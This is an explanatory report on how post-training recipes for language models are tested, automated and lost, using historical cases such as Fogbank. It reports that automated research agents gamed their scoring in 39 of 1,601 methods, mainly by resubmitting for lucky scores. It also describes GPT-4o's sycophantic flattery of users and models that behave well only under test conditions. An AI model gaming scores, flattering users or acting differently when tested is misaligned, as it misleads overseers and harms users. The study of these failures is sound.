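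After 104 hours and about $12,000, the team's model scored 67.3 on the six tests it was working towards, compared with 66.5 for Qwen's own release of July 2025. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know existed, it scored 48.2 to Qwen's 47.9. These leads are too small to mean much, and under the settings the agents had used during the campaign, the official model was slightly ahead, 66.4 to 66.1. Still, matching the developer is remarkable, and the hidden test results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned the visible tests.

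Newcomers with no personal contact reached the standard of the original builders, which seems to be the opposite of what Collins found. However, they had feedback that the laser builders lacked. They had 255 full evaluations, each with a score for every test and the model's answers to read.

The four agents also had help from other people's work. The environment supplied working starter code for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging models. Within the first hour, all four chose the same public collection of worked reasoning, and stronger models had written much of the public data. The agents noticed problems with the format, length and difficulty of their examples but rarely checked whether the answers were right. This would probably have hurt their results more if they'd had to build the data themselves. Repeating the campaign without data from stronger models would be a better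 test of their skill.

The agents' quick agreement on one recipe may also be a weakness. They dropped their later alternatives after these scored lower, so the choice may have been sound. But Zhou and colleagues think the team's clearest limit was that it tried few different ideas, since four copies of a model start with the same assumptions. The laser laboratories wasted months by not talking to one another, but one of them, working separately, thought of using a banister rail.

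### Learning from records of experiments

Agents can also learn from the kind of record that papers leave out. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 350 complete histories of agents post-training models, including the plans, failed attempts and corrections. They kept a history only if the resulting model had closed more than half the gap between the base model and the official one. They fine-tuned the large language model GLM-5.3 on these histories.

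Its score on a later version of PostTrainBench rose from 36.6 to 45.6. Zheng and colleagues also broke the histories into decisions and had GLM-5.3 judge the quality of each one. When they masked the poor decisions, so that the model could read them but did not learn to imitate them, the score rose to 48.2. The official model scored 61.2. These figures are for six tests and one base model, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above.

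More than three-quarters of the improvement came from the unmasked histories. An agent apparently learns more by following another's work from start to finish, as an apprentice would, than by having its mistakes pointed out. It is less clear that the agent learned good judgment in general. Zheng and colleagues trained the same model that had graded the decisions, so it would have been trained on any bad habit it failed to recognise.

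A laboratory already has records of its own failed runs and could train an agent on them. Knowledge that now moves when a researcher leaves could then also spread in a form that is easy to copy. Its ownership would also be clearer, because a file of experiment histories is much more like a document than a person's judgment is.

### Agents compared with 28 researchers

In the Anthropic work mentioned earlier, which used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues mainly studied whether agents could correct undesirable behaviour. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, such as deception, flattery of the user and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw its scores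 and tried again. It could not copy a stronger model's answers or use the test questions.

For each test, they calculated

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

and then took the geometric mean over three to five tests. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third would therefore score zero overall. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement held up on a test the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

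For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and ran training three times with each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

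Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was very uneven. The human researchers submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents could correct a method that had failed on one test. This was a large advantage because the score drops to zero if any single test fails to improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates how good the method is. Much of the skill in post-training is reacting to results, which the researchers had no chance to do. A fairer experiment would give them the same two days, computing power and feedback as the agents.

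In the experiment, starting the agents from a researcher's proposal made no difference to how well they did. In single runs on flattery, removing the survey of earlier papers reduced the share of the gap they closed from 29 to 21 percent, and preventing them from reading one another's results reduced it from 23 to 17 percent. The agents also followed the literature closely, and 98 percent of their methods for flattery were variations on one published approach. They could learn a lot from papers, at least when they could test what they read within the hour.

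Chen and colleagues then tried a harder case, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. However, the checkpoint had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing directly for the audit that measured the result. Nobody has yet checked whether the improvement would survive the further reinforcement learning used for production models.

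Agents also looked for ways around the rules in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 ended up as a reported result.

All of these agents learned with a score to guide them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about research where no reliable score exists and people struggle to judge the work. There, an agent could produce a convincing result with a serious error that neither it nor its supervisors noticed, leading a company to conclude wrongly that its next model was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their method does not cover such cases, since without a test for a failure their agents have no score to improve.

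## How rules of thumb are tested

A score can mislead researchers as easily as it can mislead an agent. In 2025, several groups retested popular rules for post-training and found that some of the published gains were no larger than the noise, while others depended on the model family or training length.

### What a sound test needs

Many teams copied *DAPO* in raising the upper clipping limit from the traditional 20 percent to 28 percent. To test this rule, a team could train two copies of a model that differ only in the limit and compare their scores on a set of mathematics problems. If the copy with the higher limit scores 5 points higher, the rule may be good, but the difference could also have other causes.

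One is a weak baseline. If the team tuned the learning rate only for the higher limit, the 5 points could come from the tuning. Even the prompt can matter more than a change in training, as it did with DeepSeek's template. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a single worked example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0 to 75.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, without any training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt unrelated to mathematics improved the same model's score by 19.4 percent over Qwen's default prompt.

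The 5 points could also be luck. A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so its score changes each time the test is run. Training is also partly random, so a second run of the same recipe produces a slightly different model. Repeating the test averages out only the randomness in the answers. To find out how much the results of training vary, the team has to train again with the same recipe, which takes far more compute.

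Even a real gain may hold only for one base model, at one size, after a certain amount of training. So the team needs to test the rule on several model families and at more than one size. It also needs a score that rises when the model gets better at what the team cares about.

### How noisy is a test with 30 problems?

Many papers on reasoning report scores on AIME 2024, a year's worth of problems from an American mathematics competition. There are only 30. If a model has a 50 percent chance on each problem, the standard error of its score is

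√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.25/30) = 0.091

or about 9 points. The difference between two such scores is noisier by a factor of √2, so its standard error is about 13 points. At the usual 95 percent threshold, one model would need to lead by 1.96 standard errors, about 25 points or eight problems, before a team could rule out luck. The 5 points in the example are less than two problems.

To detect a gain of size d at that threshold, each run needs about

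n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96/d)²

problems. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05, that is roughly 770. This is still optimistic, because a true gain of 5 points would come out above the threshold only about half the time. Catching it 80 percent of the time would take about 1,570 problems.

These figures treat the two runs as independent. But both models answer the same problems, so a team can look only at the problems where they disagree. If they disagree on 20 percent, this simple change reduces the number of problems needed from 770 to about 300, which is still ten times as many as AIME provides.

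Giving a model the same 30 problems many times reduces the error in its score less than it seems to. A model that always solved the same 15 problems and never solved the others would score exactly 50 percent every time, so its score would appear to have no error. But it could easily score 40 or 60 percent on a different 30 problems of the same difficulty.

### Retesting published models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured this noise by testing nine models 20 times each. On AIME 2024, changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 15 points, as did changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved scores by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten repeats for any test this small.

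They then retested published models with one set of software, the best sampling settings for each model, and ten repeats on the small tests. These are some of the results, in percent, with the standard deviation across repeats for AIME:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | starting point for the next three | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 |
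| Open-RS1 | reinforcement learning | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | reinforcement learning | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 |
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | starting point for the next one | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 |
| OpenThinker | fine-tuning on reasoning examples | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 | 88.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent, but in the retest none of their three models was significantly better than its starting point. STILL-3 probably did get better at the 30 AIME 2024 problems, where its lead averaged 6 points over ten repeats, or about 2.6 standard errors. On the 2025 problems its lead was only 1.7 points. Of the models that began from R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR had large gains that held up across the tests.

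The rule that further reinforcement learning improves an already distilled model mostly failed. Reinforcement learning did improve base models. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3 to as much as 79.4 percent on MATH-500, though Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9. Supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning did best, and its gains carried over to AIME 2025.

This last result does not compare the two training methods fairly, because the fine-tuned models learned from a stronger model's reasoning, while the models trained by reinforcement learning learned from their own attempts. All the retested models in the comparison were also derived from Qwen2.5. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested finished models without retraining them, so they could not tell whether DeepScaleR's recipe would work as well a second time.

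### Random rewards that worked on Qwen

Qwen turned out to be an unusually forgiving model to test a reward on. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same questions and changed only what earned a point:

| What earned the point | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 |
| the model's own most common answer, out of 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
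| a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| nothing: the code awarded points at random, half the time | 21.4 |
| putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss produced a 21-point gain, which a team could have published as evidence for a new reward. Tests on eight other models make the result easier to interpret. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the faulty rewards, while Llama and OLMo models nearly always stayed flat or got worse. The OLMo models improved significantly only when correct answers were rewarded.

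Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that training might be strengthening. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. After training on faulty rewards, the model wrote code in about 90 percent or more of its answers.

This habit can explain only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, increasing the share of answers written in code from 65 to 90 percent would have raised the overall score from 49.4 to 57.6, about 8 of the 21 points gained. Even always writing code would have raised the score to only 60.9. The model's answers must also have become more accurate for some other reason.

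In June 2025 the team offered hypotheses about how even a random reward could have this effect, but left the exact mechanism to future work. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues explained it by a bias in clipping. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on each token should cancel out on average. But if clipping limits increases to 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012 and loses some of its upward pushes, while a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit, which is above 1. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are and extracts no information from the rewards.

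Another explanation is that Qwen's training data already contained the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results with Qwen2.5 to this contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to shortcuts inside the network for recalling memorised answers. The second paper identifies leaked questions as those the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, but this method would also catch questions the model now solves because it writes more code. The memorisation account does fit one of Shao and colleagues' results. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than any of the models' training data, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

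Random rewards can improve Qwen, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found two kinds of reasoning task on which faulty rewards improved Llama as well. Whether such rewards help seems to depend on whether the model can already do the task in some form before training.

Published methods had the same weakness. Shao and colleagues retested two of them, one that trains on a single example and another that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. Both worked consistently on Qwen but usually brought no gain on other model families. If a reward has improved only Qwen's mathematics scores, that is very weak evidence that it works, because random rewards improve those scores too.

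### Tricks that depend on the starting model

Researchers have given contradictory advice about the details of reinforcement learning, partly because they used different models and data. A team led from Alibaba tested several popular tricks in the same software for *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both the base models and the versions Qwen had already post-trained. The training sets were easy, medium or hard, with 5,000 problems in each.

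| Trick | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| raise the upper clipping limit from 20 to 28 percent | post-trained models | base models, which sometimes got worse |
| give every token equal weight in the loss | base models | post-trained models, which usually did better with equal weight for every reply |
| ignore replies that hit the length limit | a limit of 8,000 tokens | a limit of 20,000 tokens, where the benefit was much smaller |
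| stop dividing rewards by their standard deviation | easy problems | hard problems, where it made little difference |

The choice of weights can strongly affect how much a long reply counts. If one reply has 100 tokens and another has 10,000, weighting replies equally gives each one half the weight in the loss, while weighting tokens equally gives the long reply 99 percent.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can destabilize training on easy problems, where nearly every answer earns the same reward and the standard deviation is small. When 99 percent of answers are right, the division multiplies the rewards by ten, which can make the updates too large.

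*DAPO*'s limit of 28 percent worked for some models but not others. The post-trained 4-billion-parameter model did best at 32 percent, the highest value Liu and colleagues tried, while the 8-billion-parameter model did best at 28 percent. They then combined two tricks that had helped base models, equal weight for tokens and a more stable way of scaling rewards. This combination beat both GRPO and the more elaborate *DAPO* on the Qwen3 base models.

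These results are more useful for choosing what to try than for establishing what works. The Alibaba team's published configuration lists a single random seed, and the shaded bands on the team's graphs show how much a curve fluctuated during a run, which is little evidence of how a second run would differ. The team acknowledges that other model families might behave differently. Given Shao and colleagues' results, a finding based only on Qwen needs testing on other families more than most findings do.

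### When short runs pick the wrong recipe

Scale is the most expensive thing to test. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time to do it. They described each training run by a curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the share of answers that are right after C hours of computing, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling the run is approaching. C_mid is the point at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply it climbs.

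Suppose two recipes start at 0.20 and both have B = 1. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 0.50 and gets halfway there after 1,000 hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 0.60 and gets halfway there after 4,000. At 4,000 hours the fast recipe leads by 0.44 to 0.40. They draw level at 8,000 hours, and by 16,000 the slow recipe leads by 0.52 to 0.48. A team that could run only 4,000 hours would choose the recipe with the lower ceiling, even with accurate measurements.

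Khatri and colleagues found this pattern with larger batches and longer replies, which both slowed early progress but led to better final results. The curves let them predict such reversals without finishing every run. For their main recipe, ScaleRL, they fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and the run followed it closely up to 100,000 hours.

They also trained ScaleRL three times to see how much the ceiling varied, and arrived at a margin of ±0.02. Each run took 16,000 hours, so estimating the margin took about 48,000. With it they could tell which rules affected the ceiling. Several tricks that practitioners thought would raise the best achievable score, such as changing how the loss is averaged or how rewards are scaled, mostly changed how fast a run reached its ceiling. The Alibaba team's preferred way of scaling rewards was marginally the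 best of the three tested, but all three performed similarly.

The software that generates replies and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the margin of error. Yet when Khatri and colleagues removed the fix from the finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well. The fix helped again on a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, so an ablation on the small model alone would have made the fix look unnecessary.

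Most of these experiments were on mathematics, but joint training on mathematics and code followed equally regular curves. The runs by Khatri's team and the Alibaba team don't help settle the dispute over the KL penalty, because both teams left the penalty out.

### One attempt or many

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking, as it did in 1942 when NACA engineers compared rivets by yield load and by breaking load. Researchers usually report pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right, which matters if a program can check them all and keep a correct one.

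Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance on every problem. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 percent chance on half the problems and no chance on the others:

| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this behavior in real models. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw no consistent loss of this kind, but they tested only up to ten attempts, a range in which the base model in the example is still far behind.

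Work from October 2026 narrows the claims further. In *LUMOS* (2026), reinforcement learning's advantage over fine-tuning in mathematics did not carry over to code. On one coding test, OLMo 2 models trained either way did about equally well with one attempt, but the fine-tuned ones did better with more. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced a base model's token with the trained model's only where the two differed, about 4 percent of the time. This recovered 90.5 percent of the gain in pass@1. They also tried fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait", which are supposed to make a model reconsider. These rules don't capture when the trained model would change course, and they did not reproduce the benefit of the replacements.

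### The update that felt slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version had good scores, but it was noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI should not have released it. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

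Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills and behaviour, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. Expert staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". The automated tests of the April update generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like it. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy either.

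OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model update because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

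The cause was probably an interaction between several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, each of which had looked beneficial. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Testing the changes one at a time could not have revealed this, just as testing two data sources separately can't reveal how they interact.

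### When should judgment outweigh a metric?

Willison, a software developer, wrote in May 2025 that OpenAI's biggest mistake seemed to be letting the automated tests and the user trial overrule the experts' vibe checks. A good argument for this view is that the update was trained partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the user trial partly counted the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval will do well in a trial that measures approval. The experts' unease was more independent evidence, though it was vaguer and came from fewer people.

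Still, anyone who reads about the episode already knows how it ended, and OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. If 5 updates in 100 were bad, and testers objected to 80 percent of the bad ones and 20 percent of the good ones, they would object to 4 bad updates and 19 good ones. A company that acted on every objection would hold back nearly five good updates for each bad one.

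The testers also had little chance to learn from experience. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, too few to show whether a tester's instinct is reliable. A riveter, by comparison, got feedback on hundreds of joints in a week. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, it can be very hard to identify what is wrong with an odd model, people may talk themselves into thinking it is good or bad, and relying on qualitative judgments "feels risky."

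Practitioners have also judged badly where good measurements exist. Most would have said that a random reward could not improve a model by 21 points, and many believed that certain tricks raised the best performance a model could reach, when those tricks mostly made training faster.

How much a warning counts should depend on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. In the example above, delaying five good updates to catch one bad one is probably worthwhile if a warning leads to a week of extra testing, but probably not if it leads the company to throw away months of work. OpenAI could have treated "slightly off" as a reason to find out what was off, by reading more conversations and writing a test for whatever the testers noticed. If the new test had found nothing, the case for release would have been much stronger.

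A company can also improve its testers' judgment by having them compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which, write down what they expect to go wrong before they see any scores, and keep a record of whose predictions were right. After enough releases, it would know whose concerns to take seriously. Until then, testers' judgment deserves the most weight when they object to something no metric covers, or when the metric rewards the same thing the training did.

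OpenAI went further and committed to blocking releases over behaviour such as deception or unreliability, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when user trials look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase before release. The commitment is sensible, but it gives staff no rule for telling a serious objection from a dislike of the new tone.

### Why honesty and restraint are harder to test

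A team that changes its clipping limit can check the result against thousands of problems with known answers. A rule such as "don't reward the model for agreeing with the user" is meant to make the model more honest, but much of honesty can't be checked against known answers.

A team can test for some forms of sycophancy by asking factual questions twice, once neutrally and once with the user insisting on a wrong answer, and counting how often the model switches to the wrong answer. But the GPT-4o update also went wrong in conversations where no fact was in dispute. If someone writes that he is about to leave his job because his manager is an idiot, whether a supportive reply is kind or reckless depends on information the model doesn't have, so two careful raters could disagree without either necessarily being wrong.

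The easiest measure of honesty, user approval, can also rise when a model becomes less honest. More correct answers on a mathematics test are nearly always good, even if the test doesn't measure everything, but more approval may mean that the model has become more helpful or that it has started to flatter users. OpenAI admitted in its first statement about the episode, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The harm from bad encouragement may appear weeks after the user has clicked thumbs-up.

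Tests of restraint have a different problem, because a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. A team therefore has to measure both harmful answers and needless refusals, and decide how many needless refusals it will accept to prevent one harmful answer. A rule that cuts harmful answers from 2 percent to 1 percent but raises needless refusals from 3 percent to 6 percent is an improvement for some uses but not others.

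Noise is a bigger problem for serious failures because they are rare. Suppose one recipe produces a dangerous reply once in 1,000 prompts and another once in 2,000. By the same kind of calculation as before, a team would need about 23,000 prompts per recipe to have an even chance of detecting the difference, compared with 770 for the 5-point gain in mathematics. Few teams could afford that if people have to judge the replies. But even a rate of one in 1,000 matters in a widely used model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had sent only one message a week, that rate would have produced 500,000 dangerous replies a week.

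A model may also behave well only under test conditions, as some of the inoculated models did until a related prompt brought back the bad behaviour. This is less of a concern in mathematics, because a model that can solve a new problem in a test can usually solve a similar one elsewhere.

These difficulties affect which tests can block a release. In April 2025, OpenAI's blocking safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI was extending its tests for hallucination and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block launches. A team under pressure to release will tend to compromise on the rules it can't yet measure well, even if it considers them just as important. Better tests would help, as they did for Anthropic's automated researchers, but only to the extent that their scores measure what they are meant to.

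## How recipe knowledge is lost and recovered

A team without a good test for a rule may not notice when people stop following the rule or forget why it mattered. Teams can lose knowledge in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| What goes missing | Example | What a team can do |
|---|---|---|
| a skill, when the people who had it leave | a riveter's sense of pressure | have newcomers practise, preferably beside someone who still has the skill |
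| the reason for a setting | a clipping limit copied from an old project | change the setting and see what happens |
| data or software | a deleted dataset, or a program that runs only on old machines | find a substitute and check how closely the results match |
| the fit between the knowledge and the model | a KL coefficient chosen for an older kind of training | test it again on the new model |

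Only the lost skill involves tacit knowledge in the strict sense. Someone leaving doesn't prove that a skill was lost, because the colleagues who stay may have it too.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

The best-known argument that a modern technology could fade away is about nuclear weapons. Most people assume that nobody can uninvent them, since so much of the physics is public. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that people could, in an "important (though qualified) sense". Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

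1. Documents can preserve explicit knowledge indefinitely, but a skill dies out if nobody practises it or passes it on.
2. Designing and making nuclear weapons takes skill as well as explicit knowledge.
3. If all design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skill could therefore disappear.
4. Anyone who then wanted a weapon would have to reinvent much of it, because old drawings would not be enough.

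The second premise needs the most support. The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), starts with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The first plan was for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Its founders already understood most of the physics but had badly underestimated the practical work.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer programs left out some of the physics, so they needed judgment to know when to trust a result. A new designer took about five years to become useful. One experienced designer tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". Factory staff had to fill gaps in the specifications, which were never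 complete enough to guarantee an identical product.

The last kind of evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the American bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years, even though it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and wrote a manual from memory. Its research establishment was planned for fewer than 400 people and grew to more than 5,000.

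This evidence has weaknesses, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged several. Some of the testimony came from people who opposed a nuclear test ban or whose jobs were at risk. The designers had worked on sophisticated weapons, and simpler ones may need less judgment. Britain was also short of money and skilled staff, so the five years don't reflect missing know-how alone. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell, every country's first test worked, which suggests that determined newcomers can succeed without much help.

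Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. The experiment seems to support the sceptics, but the physicists only had to produce a design, whereas the Soviet team had most of its trouble with engineering and production.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also conceded that a future team would know the task was possible, could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power, and might find a simpler route. With those concessions, it is plausible that, as they concluded, rebuilding the weapons after a long enough break would be possible but slow and expensive. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) accordingly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, alongside changes to its materials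 and institutions.

A nuclear weapons laboratory can also lose its designers' judgment even if it keeps all its staff and documents. Designers learned which of their predictions to trust by comparing them with nuclear test results. After a test ban, younger designers could no longer check their predictions this way.

### Remaking Fogbank

The United States had a real but much smaller problem of this sort with Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

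The NNSA knew this was a serious risk. It planned to open a new factory early enough to spend two years relearning the process, to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to look into an easier material. The factory opened about a year late, and the agency moved the pilot plant's funding elsewhere for a time. It also dropped the alternative material in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The agency had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead programme that such assumptions are often wrong.

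In March 2007, the NNSA found problems in its final batches. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to an alternative material, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant ready while it waited.

The cause was a missing impurity, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a 2009 article from Los Alamos. The new team had reconstructed the process from historical records, and its product was purer than the original. Fogbank had worked partly because of the impurity, so the team had to change the process to put it back.

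The original makers had apparently never specified or controlled the impurity, and did not know that their process depended on it. If so, a retired expert could not have told the new team to include it, though she might have noticed sooner that something was wrong with the batches. One of Collins's lasers had also worked for a reason its makers did not know.

The NNSA disputed the auditors' account. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the agency's answers, in which it denied losing the recipe or forgetting how to make the material, but accepted that the departure of experienced staff had made the work harder. The agency had an obvious interest in denying the loss, but the two accounts are closer than they sound. The surviving records were enough to reconstruct the steps, but did not show which properties of the product mattered.

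Poor management also explains much of the delay. In a separate post, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the auditors had found badly run programmes, not a lack of technical expertise. The figures partly support this, since the delay in opening the factory was almost exactly as long as the delay to the warhead. With the extra year, the NNSA might have found the impurity on schedule. But it would still have had to solve that problem, and it expected relearning to be difficult enough to set aside two years for it.

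*Curating the Stockpile*, by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, complains that advocates of new warheads cited the loss of Fogbank know-how as a reason to build them, when production only needed some emphasis. That makes the recovery sound easier than it was, since the agency had already made Fogbank a top priority in 2007 and still missed its deadline.

Other weapons materials raise the same problem as Fogbank. The War Zone recounts that in 2020 one of the auditors reminded Congress of the episode because future warheads would need explosives that the NNSA had not made at scale since 1993. Los Alamos now works continuously to preserve knowledge, using archives and new ways of training weapons staff (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

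### Rebuilding OpenAI's 2019 code

In 2019, OpenAI released the code it had used to train GPT-2, an early language model, by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using an algorithm called PPO. In 2023, Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rebuilt the code in PyTorch, the software library most researchers now use, and described the work in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

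They also wanted to run the original code to compare the two versions during training. They had to use a public version of one dataset, a collection of books, because OpenAI had lost the original while moving between cloud providers. The code relied on an old release of TensorFlow, another software library, that did not work on newer graphics processors. It also needed so much memory that they could run it on only one kind of rented machine, with eight large processors of an older type.

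Once they had both versions running, they could look for differences in the recorded measurements and trace them back to the code. One of the differences was in Adam, the standard method for turning gradients into updates. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, m, and another of its square, v, both corrected for having started at zero. At step t, with learning rate α, the two libraries compute

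PyTorch: update = α·m / (√v + ε)

TensorFlow: update = α·m / (√v + ε/√(1 − 0.999ᵗ))

where 0.999 is the usual setting for the second average, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. Both formulas come from the same paper, and both libraries call their constant "epsilon". At the first step, however, the square root is about 0.032, so TensorFlow's constant is effectively 32 times as large.

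Suppose ε is 10⁻⁵ and a parameter's first gradient is also 10⁻⁵. PyTorch then moves the parameter by 0.5α, while TensorFlow moves it by about 0.03α. By step 1,000 the effective values of ε differ by only about a quarter, so the difference mainly affects the start of training. Huang and colleagues found that it mattered little for the smallest GPT-2. With the largest, PyTorch's Adam made the early updates much larger, and the policy's divergence from the reference rose sharply. They fixed this by writing a TensorFlow-style Adam for PyTorch.

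Two teams could exactly follow a seemingly complete report that names Adam as the optimiser and gives its learning rate and ε, and still make different updates.

Another difference was how the code handled the filler tokens that pad short prompts. A language model uses the position of each token as well as its content. If a prompt has 40 real tokens and 24 filler tokens, the reply should start at position 40, counting from zero. Code that counts the filler starts the reply at 64, which slightly changes the probabilities the model gives the reply's tokens.

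OpenAI's code skipped the filler when numbering positions. In the library Huang and colleagues used, the function that generated replies corrected the positions automatically, but the ordinary function for calculating probabilities did not unless the programmer supplied them. A programmer who missed this could generate a reply with one set of positions and calculate its probabilities with another. The training code would then measure a change in the policy that no update had caused. Huang and colleagues checked their version by reproducing the outputs of OpenAI's code for the same padded text.

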